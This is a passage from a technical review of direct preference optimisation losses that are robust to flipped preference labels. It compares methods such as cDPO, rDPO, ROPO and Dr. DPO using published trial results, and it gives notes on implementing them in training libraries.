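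Subtracting the average margin can cause mistakes. If the average rises to 3, a pair with a margin of 1 has z = −1 and a flip weight of 0.91, even though the model ranks the two responses as labelled. The gradient weight is then −0.47, so training pushes the model away from that label. The risk is small while the average margin is small compared with the spread, but it grows as the model learns the labels.

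The formula also detects ties poorly, because the tie score is never the highest when the constants are equal. At z = 0, all three weights are one third, so the pair gets ordinary DPO. A larger constant for ties would change this, but Cho, Ahn and Yun do not list the constants in their table of recipes.

In the PLC-DPO paper's own measurements, the tie weight is only slightly higher for ties. When 30% of UltraFeedback pairs were replaced with pairs whose responses had equal scores, a model trained on the original data gave the replacements an average tie weight of 0.094 and the rest 0.084. In MultiPref, the average was 0.081 where annotators were unanimous and 0.100 where "tie" was the most common answer. These differences are statistically clear but small. In a separate run with 5% added ties, the difference between the correct-label and flip weights was 4.5 times smaller on the added pairs.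 PLC-DPO thus seems to neutralise ties mainly by giving the correct-label and flip cases similar weights, which a method with only those two cases can also do to some extent.

### Learning the weights by bilevel optimisation

Another approach is to learn which weights produce the best model. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses bilevel optimisation, in which one problem is nested inside another. The inner problem is to train the language model on weighted noisy pairs, and the outer problem is to choose weights that make the resulting model perform well on a separate objective.

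The right weights can undo the shrinkage that flips cause. Let q be the probability that a label names the first response, and let g₁ and g₂ be the weights on labels for the first and the second response. The best margin is then

log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g₁/g₂)

For P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, labels that favour the first response need 3.2 times the weight of labels that favour the second to raise the margin from 1.05 back to 2.20. Qu and colleagues prove that solving the bilevel problem gives this ratio if the outer objective uses clean preference probabilities and the weights can vary freely between pairs. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them without clean labels.

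In practice, a small neural network computes the weights from the margin and the sum of the two implicit rewards. The weights are always positive, so the method can weaken a label but not reverse it.

Earlier methods of this kind usually needed a validation set with reliable labels. Qu and colleagues instead ask whether the model ranks two responses the same way after the prompt has gone through machine translation from English to Chinese and back. The responses stay unchanged. One training step works like this:

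1. Weight a batch of training pairs and compute a trial update of the language model.
2. Let the updated model rank other pairs from the noisy data, ignoring their labels. Keep only those for which it gives one response a probability of at least 0.6.
3. Compute the loss on the same pairs with the translated prompts, treating the rankings from step 2 as labels.
4. For each training pair in the batch, estimate whether more weight on it would have lowered that loss, and adjust the weight network accordingly.
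5. Discard the trial update and make the real one with the new weights.

Calculating step 4 exactly would require differentiating through the trial update, which needs a lot of memory. Qu and colleagues instead move the model's weights slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient of the outer loss and compare each pair's training loss at the two points. They also use LoRA, which leaves far fewer weights to move.

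The learned weights separate unaltered labels from flipped ones, but less well as noise rises. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, unaltered pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. At 40%, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On Anthropic-HH at 40%, they were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished them.

A model can also be consistent without being correct. If it always ranks the longer reply higher, it will rank a pair the same way whatever the wording of the prompt, and the outer objective will reward that consistency.

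### PerpCorrect, R3M and soft labels

PerpCorrect, which Kong, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects the dataset before the main training run. It compares the perplexity of the two responses in each pair, where perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If the preferred response has much higher perplexity than the rejected one, the label may be flipped. The comparison needs a model that already reflects the intended preferences, so the method first trains a surrogate model on a small set of clean pairs. It then adds the training pairs with the most clear-cut comparisons, reversing labels where necessary, and retrains the surrogate. Once the surrogate separates correct labels from flipped ones well enough, PerpCorrect reverses the remaining suspect labels and passes the data to an ordinary alignment method.

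R3M, by Bukharin and colleagues (2024), treats corrupted labels as rare outliers. It adds a correction δ ≥ 0 to the margin of each pair and charges a penalty λδ for using it:

loss = −log σ(m + δ) + λδ

For λ between 0 and 1, the best δ is log(1/λ − 1) − m if this is positive, and zero otherwise. A pair with δ = 0 keeps its DPO weight, and a pair with a positive δ gets a weight of exactly λ, so the correction caps the gradient weight at λ. At λ = 0.8, every pair with a margin below −1.39 has a weight of 0.8. The correction limits the influence of a flipped label but doesn't remove it, and it fits the assumption of rare outliers best when few pairs reach the cap.

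A third option is to collect better labels. If four of five annotators prefer a response, a developer can record a soft label of p = 0.8 instead of a plain win. A developer can also compute p by applying the sigmoid function to the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses. Using p in the loss gives cDPO with ε = 1 − p for each pair. The extra votes reduce chance errors but do not undo the shrinkage that flips cause.

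Furuta and colleagues use soft labels differently in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). They replace the likelihood of each response with a geometric average of both likelihoods, weighted by p. In the DPO loss, this multiplies the margin by 2p − 1:

loss = −log σ((2p − 1)m)

Under geometric averaging, an evenly split pair has no effect because 2p − 1 is zero. At p = 0.75, both methods start with a gradient weight of 0.25. When the margin reaches 1.10, the weight is zero under the soft cDPO loss but still 0.18 under geometric averaging, which has no finite target margin. Furuta and colleagues prefer this because they want the model to write better responses rather than reproduce the annotators' split. However, geometric averaging doesn't limit memorisation when p is wrong.

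### When the model confirms its own mistakes

Under RE-PO, a model can reinforce its own early mistakes. Suppose a labeller is always right, but the model agrees with half of their labels and disagrees with the other half, each by a margin of 3. If the margins stay fixed, the full update lowers the labeller's estimated reliability from 0.90 to 0.65, then 0.53, then 0.51, approaching 0.50. At 0.50 the labels have no influence, even though they would correct the model's mistakes.

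The opposite failure occurs when the model has memorised the labels. If every label has a margin of 3, every posterior is about 0.99 at a = 0.9, and the estimated reliabilities rise towards 1. RE-PO then treats even the flipped labels as correct. The model therefore needs enough training to learn the general pattern before its margins are used to estimate label reliability, but not so much that it memorises exceptions.

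The table summarises how each method limits these failures and what it costs.

| Method | Protection | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Instruction-tuned starting model, high initial trust in labels | About 11% more training time on average, 32–40% with SimPO |
| FA-DPO | Warm-up, features that ignore the label's direction | A small regression, with no extra pass over the data |
| PLC-DPO | Warm-up, gradual correction, ordinary DPO for uncertain cases | No measurable extra time |
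| Meta-reweighted DPO | Agreement between two wordings of a prompt | Translation, a trial update and two further loss calculations per step |
| PerpCorrect | Small set of clean pairs | Labelling those pairs and training a surrogate model |
| R3M | Penalty on each correction | One extra number per pair |
| Soft labels | Judgements from outside the training run | More annotators or a reward model |

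FA-DPO performed much better when Xu and colleagues trained the language model for a while before fitting the flip regression. They tested this warm-up on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic-HH with better preferred responses, after flipping 20% of the labels. The language model ranked 97% to 99% of test pairs correctly with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it. This suggests that fitting the flip model too early can harm the language model's training, although HH Golden is an unusually easy dataset on which ordinary DPO reaches 99% with clean labels.

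PLC-DPO starts with a warm-up, using ordinary DPO for the first 7% of training, and then phases in its corrections. With 20% of labels flipped, a random flipped pair had a 73% chance of getting a higher flip weight than a random unaltered pair, compared with 50% for guessing. Extending the warm-up to 30% of training did not change the 73% figure, so early mistakes probably did not determine the outcome in that run.

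Flips on hard pairs gave a much worse result. With 5% of labels flipped, the chance was only 29%, so PLC-DPO usually gave the flipped labels more weight than the unaltered ones. The chance rose to 49% with 20% flipped and to 59% with 30%. Cho, Ahn and Yun point out that the unaltered labels contain errors too, and they do not treat the weights as a check of the dataset. But a figure as low as 29% means that the model's ranking of these pairs often matched the flipped label, and weighting by the same model's margin cannot correct that.

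They also compared the flip weights with a separate reward model's preferences on 8,000 unaltered pairs. A pair whose label contradicted the reward model's preference had a 78% chance of having a higher flip weight than a pair whose label matched it. This is better evidence than self-agreement, but it is weaker if the two models share biases. For example, if both give higher scores to long or confident replies, they can produce the same wrong correction.

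Clean labels could expose such a shared bias if the people who check them do not have it too. Qu and colleagues tried both their translation test and a small set of clean labels as the outer objective, and neither was consistently better. They suggest the clean set may not have represented the full data. But the experiment used only random flips, so it could not show the main advantage of clean labels, which is to reveal errors the model has learned consistently.

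## Trials that compare the losses

In tests with 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO (rDPO) usually beats ordinary DPO. At 20% its results are mixed, and on data without added flips it does slightly worse more often than it does better. Conservative DPO (cDPO) does not reliably beat DPO at any noise rate. Losses that give less weight to suspect pairs have the best scores, but mostly in tests run by the teams that designed those losses.

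### The first trials of robust DPO

In 2024, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared five losses on the film-review task with 40% of the training labels flipped. GPT-2 Large continued reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. The table gives the mean reward during training.

| Steps | DPO | cDPO | IPO | SLiC | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
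| 400 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99, so by this measure rDPO undid all of the damage. cDPO ended below ordinary DPO.

Nearly all the individual scores must have been close to 0 or 1. If every review scored exactly 0 or 1, a mean of 0.88 would come with a standard deviation of 0.32, which is the paper's figure for DPO. The deviations for cDPO, IPO and SLiC fit the same pattern. The mean reward is therefore roughly the share of positive reviews. After 1,000 steps, the DPO model wrote a negative review about 12% of the time and the cDPO model about 17%, while the rDPO model almost never did.

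Smoothing made training steadier. cDPO's score stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 at all five checkpoints, while DPO's ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. But a DPO run stopped after 200 steps would have scored higher than cDPO did at any checkpoint.

A flip rate of 40% is close to the worst case for smoothing. When everyone prefers the same response, flips at this rate lower the probability that DPO should learn for it from 1 to 0.60. cDPO with ε = 0.4 lowers it further, to 0.52, barely above chance. rDPO with ε = 0.4 restores it to 1.

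The choice of pairs also suited rDPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. Because the scores were near 0 or 1, most of these pairs had one positive and one negative review. A loss that keeps widening the margin does no harm when one review is clearly better, but it could exaggerate a slight preference, and the trial had almost no close pairs where this could happen. The classifier also measures only sentiment, so a model that wrote the same enthusiastic sentence every time would score close to 1.

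The comparison was repeated with RLHF. For each loss, a reward model was trained for 1,000 steps on noisy labels and then used to tune the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction, compared with 0.99 on clean labels.

Smoothing therefore helped a reward model on the same task where it hurt DPO. This may be because smoothing stops the reward model from giving extreme scores to particular reviews, which PPO could otherwise exploit. DPO has no separate reward model, so smoothing directly limits how much the language model can change. With only one result per loss, the difference could also be due to chance.

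### The same losses on real dialogue labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on Anthropic-HH with its original labels. They measured how much each loss improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's preferred replies. Llama-2-13B-chat judged GPT-2 Large's replies, and GPT-4 judged Llama-2-7B's.

| Loss | Equivalent smoothing rate | Improvement, GPT-2 Large | Improvement, Llama-2-7B |
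|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| DPO | 0 | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | −0.125 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The tuning favoured rDPO. The researchers trained it with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and chose 0.1, which gave the best ranking accuracy on part of the test set. They used the same value for cDPO without a separate search.

Searching over ε would probably not have helped cDPO much, though. All three losses are label smoothing at different rates, and for both models the result improved as the rate fell. The best ε for cDPO would probably have been close to zero, where cDPO reduces to ordinary DPO.

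The size of the test matters more, but the paper describes the test prompts only as a representative subset, without giving their number. If there were 200, the 5.4-point gap between rDPO and DPO on Llama-2-7B would be about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. With 2,000, it would be more than three standard errors.

### Results with added random flips

Later papers on new methods include cDPO and rDPO as baselines, so they test whether the 2024 results hold in other settings. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, on TL;DR and on Alpaca Comparison, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses scored by GPT-4. For the two instruction datasets, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For TL;DR, it compared the models' summaries of 500 posts with the ones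 humans preferred.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH. They measured how often the model ranked test pairs in the same order as the labels, and how often GPT-4 rated the model's replies above the dataset's preferred ones.

The table shows the results after flipping 20% or 40% of the training labels. All figures are percentages except those for film reviews, which are the mean rewards from the first trial multiplied by 100.

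| Test | DPO, 20% | cDPO, 20% | rDPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | cDPO, 40% | rDPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 86.2 | 63.6 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 58.9 | 83.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B | 56.2 | 55.4 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 55.9 |
| Alpaca, Mistral-7B | 68.3 | 61.6 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B | 46.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 44.7 | 48.2 | 49.9 |
| TL;DR, Mistral-7B | 56.8 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 52.6 |
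| TL;DR, Llama-2-7B | 42.4 | 47.4 | 49.0 | 35.2 | 43.0 | 46.0 |
| Anthropic-HH ranking, Pythia-2.8B | 61.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Anthropic-HH win rate, Pythia-2.8B | – | – | – | 49.0 | 45.7 | 53.5 |
| Film reviews, GPT-2 Large | – | – | – | 88 | 83 | 99 |

At 40%, rDPO beat DPO in all nine rows, by 0.5 to 11 points. At 20%, it won the three tests with Llama-2-7B and the ranking test, but lost all three with Mistral-7B.

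Outside the film-review task, rDPO only partly offset the effect of flipped labels. Across the six tests by Liang and colleagues, flipping 40% of labels lowered DPO's average win rate from 65.3% to 55.3%. rDPO raised the average to 59.0%, recovering a little over a third of the drop. One would expect this if limited data caused much of the drop, because rDPO's correction removes the average effect of flips but not the random variation they add.

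Liang and colleagues also suggest that rDPO falls short because it tolerates noise only when ε equals the true flip rate. But they searched for the best ε separately for each dataset and noise rate, in steps of 0.1 up to 0.4. If 20% of the original labels were already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would bring the total to 32%, close to the 0.3 they tried. A mismatch in ε therefore probably explains little of the shortfall at that noise rate.

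The largest gains for rDPO in these six tests, on Alpaca and TL;DR with Llama-2-7B, may partly reflect poor DPO runs. cDPO and IPO also beat DPO in those two tests at both noise rates. cDPO and rDPO change the DPO loss in opposite directions, so they cannot both have helped by correcting the same bias. cDPO could have helped by limiting memorisation and rDPO by restoring weakened preferences, but a weak baseline is a simpler explanation. In the other four tests, rDPO's gain at 40% noise was between 0.5 and 3 points.

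### Why smoothing does not show a steady benefit

cDPO beat DPO in 7 of the 16 comparisons in the table, and in three of those seven the difference was at most 0.2 points. The four clear gains all came from Llama-2-7B on Alpaca and TL;DR, where the DPO runs may have been poor.

The ranking results agree well with the theory that smoothing weakens preferences but preserves their order. In the trial of Wu and colleagues, the accuracies of cDPO and DPO differed by no more than 0.2 points at flip rates of 0%, 20%, 30% and 40%. But cDPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 2.9 points lower than DPO's without added flips and 3.3 points lower at 40%, a difference that ranking accuracy alone would not have shown.

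Other results fit the theory less well. Liang and colleagues used β = 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summaries, and in theory smoothing should do much more harm at 0.5 than at 0.1. Yet on TL;DR summaries with added flips, Mistral-7B did almost equally well with cDPO and DPO, while on UltraFeedback dialogue cDPO was more than 22 points worse. The weakening of preferences does not explain a gap that large at β = 0.1.

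A coding error is probably not the cause, although the paper prints the cDPO loss with ε and 1 − ε swapped. A program with that mistake would train the model mainly on reversed labels. Flipping 40% of the labels would then correct some of the training signal, so results should improve as noise rises. On UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B's win rate with cDPO instead fell from 76.3% to 58.9%.

The result for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback has a large effect on the overall comparison. At 40% flips, cDPO was 2.7 points worse than DPO on average across all six tests, but 1.5 points better when that pairing is excluded. cDPO therefore seems to have no consistent advantage over DPO, but the results are too mixed to conclude that it reliably does harm when labels are noisy.

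It did consistently worse than rDPO at high noise, however. In all nine rows of the table, rDPO had the higher score at 40%.

### Results on the original labels

Without added label flips, cDPO scored below DPO in nine of ten tests. The table gives win rates, except in rows labelled with another measure.

| Test | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, GPT-2 Large (improvement) | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
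| Anthropic-HH, Llama-2-7B (improvement) | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |
| Anthropic-HH, Pythia-2.8B (ranking accuracy) | 63.6 | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| Anthropic-HH, Pythia-2.8B | 54.4 | 51.5 | 52.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 90.6 | 76.3 | 87.0 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B | 60.5 | 54.0 | 57.8 |
| Alpaca, Mistral-7B | 69.8 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B | 51.1 | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| TL;DR, Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 59.4 | 62.4 |
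| TL;DR, Llama-2-7B | 56.8 | 52.2 | 54.8 |

rDPO beat DPO only on Anthropic-HH, and there only in three of four rows. Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-13B, without stating a noise level, and got win rates of 59.1% for DPO, 53.5% for cDPO and 60.5% for rDPO. The gain from rDPO was thus 1.5 points, compared with 5.4 in the original trial with the 7B model.

The original labels contain errors, so one might expect rDPO to help with them. Anthropic-HH has a fairly high estimated error rate, which may be why the correction did best there. GPT-4 scores determined the labels in UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and an AI judge's errors may be less random than those of many people. If GPT-4 consistently overrates some kinds of answer, rDPO will strengthen that preference instead of correcting it.

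That account does not explain the TL;DR results, where people supplied the labels and rDPO still did worse. But rDPO trailed by only 0.6 and 2.0 points on 500 posts, so the differences may be due to chance.

The range of ε that Liang and colleagues tried is another possible explanation. The printed list begins with "0,1", which probably means 0.1. If so, every rDPO run corrected for a flip rate of at least 10%, and every cDPO run smoothed by at least that much, even where neither helped. With ε = 0 as an option, tuning could have selected ordinary DPO.

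For Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, Liang and colleagues also took the DPO result (90.6%) from Zephyr, a published model trained with DPO, instead of running DPO themselves. rDPO scored 3.6 points lower, but the gap may therefore reflect differences in training as well as in the loss function.

IPO had a different disadvantage in these trials because Liang and colleagues retuned rDPO's ε for each noise rate but kept the β they had chosen on data without added flips. For IPO, lowering β has the same effect as the unbiased correction, so retuning β would have been the equivalent adjustment. IPO's average over the six tests was 64.2% without added flips, 60.9% at 20% and 56.8% at 40%, which was slightly better than rDPO at the first two rates and worse at the third.

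### What ROPO's lead consists of

ROPO gave the best result in all 18 comparisons that Liang and colleagues made. The table gives average win rates over their three datasets and two models.

| Labels flipped | DPO | IPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.3 | 64.2 | 59.9 | 63.4 | 74.9 |
| 20% | 59.3 | 60.9 | 55.9 | 60.5 | 74.1 |
| 40% | 55.3 | 56.8 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 73.0 |

These figures are for the whole method, which also drops suspect pairs and adds new ones made from the model's own responses. An ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback separates the effects of the parts.

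| Method | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| ROPO loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Full ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With 40% of labels flipped, ROPO's loss alone accounted for 3.7 points of its 5-point lead over DPO. The loss alone also beat rDPO by about 3 points at 20% and 40% flips. Filtering added up to 1.7 points. The new pairs helped at 0% and 20% but not at 40%, possibly because some of the model's own responses were better than the original responses it was trained to prefer.

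ROPO's largest lead was on TL;DR, for which the ablation gives no breakdown. With Llama-2-7B and 20% of labels flipped, ROPO won 78.0% of comparisons after three passes over the data, while DPO won 42.4% after one. After one pass each, ROPO won 58.4%, so the gap was 16 points instead of 36. ROPO improved with more passes while DPO got worse, which is a real advantage, but the new responses that ROPO keeps adding may be as important as its tolerance of flips.

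Even without added flips, ROPO beat DPO by 16 points on TL;DR with Mistral-7B. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original data contain a lot of noise. But ROPO also trains on new pairs, and the extra data could produce such a gain even if every original label were correct. DPO trained with the same new pairs would have been a fairer baseline.

### Dr. DPO in two teams' hands

Wu and colleagues reported higher ranking accuracy for Dr. DPO than for DPO or rDPO at every flip rate on Anthropic-HH. The loss is the only difference between the methods, because Dr. DPO neither drops nor adds pairs.

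| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO beat DPO by 2.6 to 4.1 points. The true difference could be larger, because the test labels also contain errors. If 20% of them are wrong at random, even a perfect model would score only 80%, and the 2.6-point lead on the original labels would correspond to 4.3 points on correct ones. If the errors instead favour a trait such as length, a model that learns the same mistake will score higher on the test.

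The win rates are harder to interpret. GPT-4 preferred the Dr. DPO model's replies in 56.7% of comparisons without added flips and in 61.7% with 40% of the labels flipped, although the model's ranking accuracy had fallen by more than 7 points. Flipped labels should not teach a model to write better replies, so the increase more likely reflects variation between training runs or in the judging. Such variation also makes the model's 12.7-point lead over DPO at 40% flipped labels less certain.

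At 40% flips, Dr. DPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32, so its lead did not come from moving further away. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models on MT-Bench, where Dr. DPO was the only variant that clearly beat DPO both with and without flips. IPO beat DPO slightly without flips and lost to it at 40% flips.

Kim and colleagues later tested Dr. DPO as a baseline for their own method, DPO-PRO. They trained Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, using the reward model Eurus-7B to define the correct preference probabilities. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, with these win rates:

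| Method | 0% flipped | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

At 30%, Dr. DPO beat DPO by 2.7 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.9 points with Eurus-7B. This supports the direction of the original result and suggests a modest effect. Kim and colleagues had no reason to favour Dr. DPO, so their result is more convincing than another win in tests run by its designers. However, they didn't include cDPO or rDPO.

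At a 30% flip rate, DPO-PRO did worse than both baselines when the reward model was the judge. The paper's table gives it at most 27.8%, compared with 28.2% for DPO and 29.1% for Dr. DPO, and its average reward was also lower. These results contradict the paper's text, which states that DPO-PRO beats both baselines at all noise levels with this judge.

DPO-PRO performed best when 60% of the labels were flipped, but most labels are wrong at that rate, so a loss can do well by learning less from them. DPO-PRO learns less from them because it stays closer to the reference model on uncertain pairs. A developer who knew that most labels were wrong could reverse them all.

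### The cost of robustness on clean labels

Most tests without added flips use labels of unknown accuracy, so they can't show how much a robust loss reduces performance when the labels are correct. The Phi-3-mini test comes closer, because Eurus-7B both defined the preferences and scored the results. Without added flips, DPO won 29.8% of comparisons and Dr. DPO won 29.4%, so Dr. DPO didn't clearly reduce performance. DPO-PRO won 32.6% at its weakest setting, ρ = 0.008, but only 27.2% at ρ = 0.1. A small ρ may therefore have helped, while a larger one prevented the model from learning useful preferences.

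Kim and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance in a second task. Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for a programme that phones new and expectant mothers with health advice. Each prompt described which mothers the health workers wanted to prioritise for a limited number of live calls, and a simulation showed which mothers each reward function would select.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
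|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| 30% | 45.0 | 54.8 | 63.9 |

In these figures, using a robust loss lowers the score by 15 to 20 points on unaltered labels and raises it by 10 to 19 points when 30% of labels are flipped. The figures may vary a lot by chance, because the dataset had only 190 different prompts and the test set was probably small. Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO also scored higher with the corrupted labels than with the original ones, by 15 and 29 points respectively, although a loss that resists noise should at best keep its score when labels get worse.

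The robust methods may also have a real disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so DPO could gain by learning that judge's preferences closely. If the labels match those preferences exactly, the robust methods lose detail by fitting the labels more cautiously.

The best available estimate of how much rDPO lowers performance is the 0.6 to 3.6 points it lost in the six tests of Liang and colleagues. This figure does not isolate the effect of rDPO on perfectly labelled data, because their lowest ε may have forced an unnecessary correction and the labels may have contained systematic errors.

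### How far chance and baselines could explain the results

Few of the differences are large enough to be convincing on their own. With 805 prompts and win rates near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points from sampling alone. With 500 posts, it is about 3.2. Judging both models on the same prompts reduces these figures somewhat, but separate training runs add variation.

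The tables in the trials above give one result per setting. The film-review paper also gives standard deviations, but they describe the variation between reviews from one model, not between training runs. The runs of Luo and colleagues had a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points. If runs in the other trials vary as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and a lead of less than 5 points could easily be due to chance.

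Agreement across tests is therefore more informative than any one score. In the six tests by Liang and colleagues, rDPO did worse than DPO on all six without added flips and better on all six at 40%. If the two losses were equally good, the chance of a given one winning all six tests would be about 1 in 64. Differences this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance alone, even though most are small. The pattern also matches the theory, in which the correction becomes more valuable as the flip rate rises.

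The evidence on the newest methods is weaker. ROPO did best in every comparison in the paper that introduced it, and Dr. DPO outperformed DPO, cDPO and rDPO on both measures in its own paper. Neither paper includes the other method, so their results don't show which is better. A team also knows its own method best and has more reason to try again after a bad result for that method than after one for a baseline.

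Cao and colleagues report a larger gain for RE-PO, which estimates the reliability of each label. They added it to DPO, IPO, SimPO and the related loss CPO, using Mistral and Llama 3 models, and AlpacaEval 2 win rates improved by up to 7.0%. That is the best result among several combinations, measured against the same loss without RE-PO. A comparison with rDPO would show more clearly whether estimating individual errors is better than correcting for one overall flip rate.

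The tests by rival teams are the best check on rDPO and cDPO. Liang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had no stake in which of the two did better, and both found that rDPO did better than cDPO when 40% of the labels were flipped. They also found much smaller benefits than the film-review trial had suggested. But they did have an interest in their own methods, ROPO and Dr. DPO, beating both, so their ranking of rDPO above cDPO is more reliable than the gaps they report between rDPO and their own methods.

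AlpacaEval's original win rate does not adjust for length, so a loss that makes answers longer may score higher if GPT-4, the judge, favours long ones. On UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B already beat text-davinci-003 in about 90% of comparisons, which leaves little room for a better method to improve on that rate, so a stronger opponent would separate the losses more clearly.

All the models are also small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters. A larger model may separate good responses from bad ones more clearly, which would make every robust loss less useful. It may also memorise individual labels more easily, which would favour losses that limit memorisation over rDPO, because rDPO rewards ever larger margins on flipped pairs too.

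### Flips that are not random

In all these comparisons, the added flips do not depend on the content of the responses, which matches the assumption behind rDPO. Its consistent wins at a 40% flip rate were therefore under the kind of noise that suits it best.

In the trial by Cho, Kim and Kim, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when flips favoured shorter replies. Wu and colleagues, using the same model and dataset, had found that Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips they tested. A loss that outperforms DPO on random flips can therefore do worse when the errors have a pattern that the model learns. The same could happen to rDPO, which can amplify systematic errors.

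## Setting the flip rate and running the losses

Software libraries usually call the assumed flip rate `label_smoothing`. Compared with ordinary DPO, raising it moves the learned preference probability towards 0.5 in cDPO and away from 0.5 in rDPO. For example, if the true preference probability P is 0.9, 20% of labels are flipped and the setting is 0.1, ordinary DPO learns a probability of 0.74, cDPO 0.69 and rDPO 0.80. Practitioners need to choose the right loss, estimate how many labels are wrong and check that the model isn't memorising the wrong ones.

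### The losses in code

A few lines of pseudocode cover all three losses:

```
m = beta * ((logp_w - ref_logp_w) - (logp_l - ref_logp_l))
given_loss    = -logsigmoid(m)
reversed_loss = -logsigmoid(-m)

dpo  = given_loss
cdpo = (1 - eps) * given_loss + eps * reversed_loss
rdpo = ((1 - eps) * given_loss - eps * reversed_loss) / (1 - 2 * eps)
```

Here logp_w and logp_l are the trained model's log probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, and the two values starting with ref_ come from the reference model.

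TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has changed how users select these losses. In the manual for version 0.7.10, Hugging Face told users to set the loss type to "cdpo", although the manual's list of allowed values omits it. By version 0.9.4, Hugging Face had dropped that name. Users got cDPO by setting label_smoothing above zero with the default loss, "sigmoid", and rDPO by setting the loss type to "robust". A manual from shortly before version 0.29 has the same instructions.

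The current manual, which lists 1.10 as the latest stable version, no longer mentions cDPO. Hugging Face now describes label_smoothing as a setting for rDPO and for EXO, another preference loss. The default is 0, so a user who selects "robust" and changes nothing else gets ordinary DPO. For rDPO the value must be below 0.5, because the formula divides by zero at 0.5. The manual does not explain how the setting affects the default loss, so anyone who wants cDPO should test the setting before a long run.

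Old scripts need the same check because, as Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* explains, the developers spread the breaking changes needed for version 1.0 over earlier releases. TRL also has a `label_smoothing_factor` setting, which smooths the targets for individual tokens in ordinary training and has nothing to do with preference labels.

Among other libraries, PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* implements cDPO but not rDPO. Zare Chavoshi's (2025) *Source code for easydel.trainers.direct_preference_optimization_trainer._fn* implements both, with "sigmoid" for cDPO and "robust" for rDPO. Its IPO and hinge losses accept a label_smoothing value but don't use it. A user who wants the unbiased correction for IPO can multiply β by 1 − 2ε instead.

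Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes a recipe for reproducing the rDPO paper, with ε = 0.1, β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001. That learning rate is a thousand times TRL's default, so it is a poor starting point for fine-tuning all the weights of a different model.

### Telling cDPO from rDPO

Published formulas are not always a reliable guide to which loss a team used. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, print the following formula under the name rDPO and credit it to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues:

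(1 − ε) · (loss on the given label) + ε · (loss on the reversed label)

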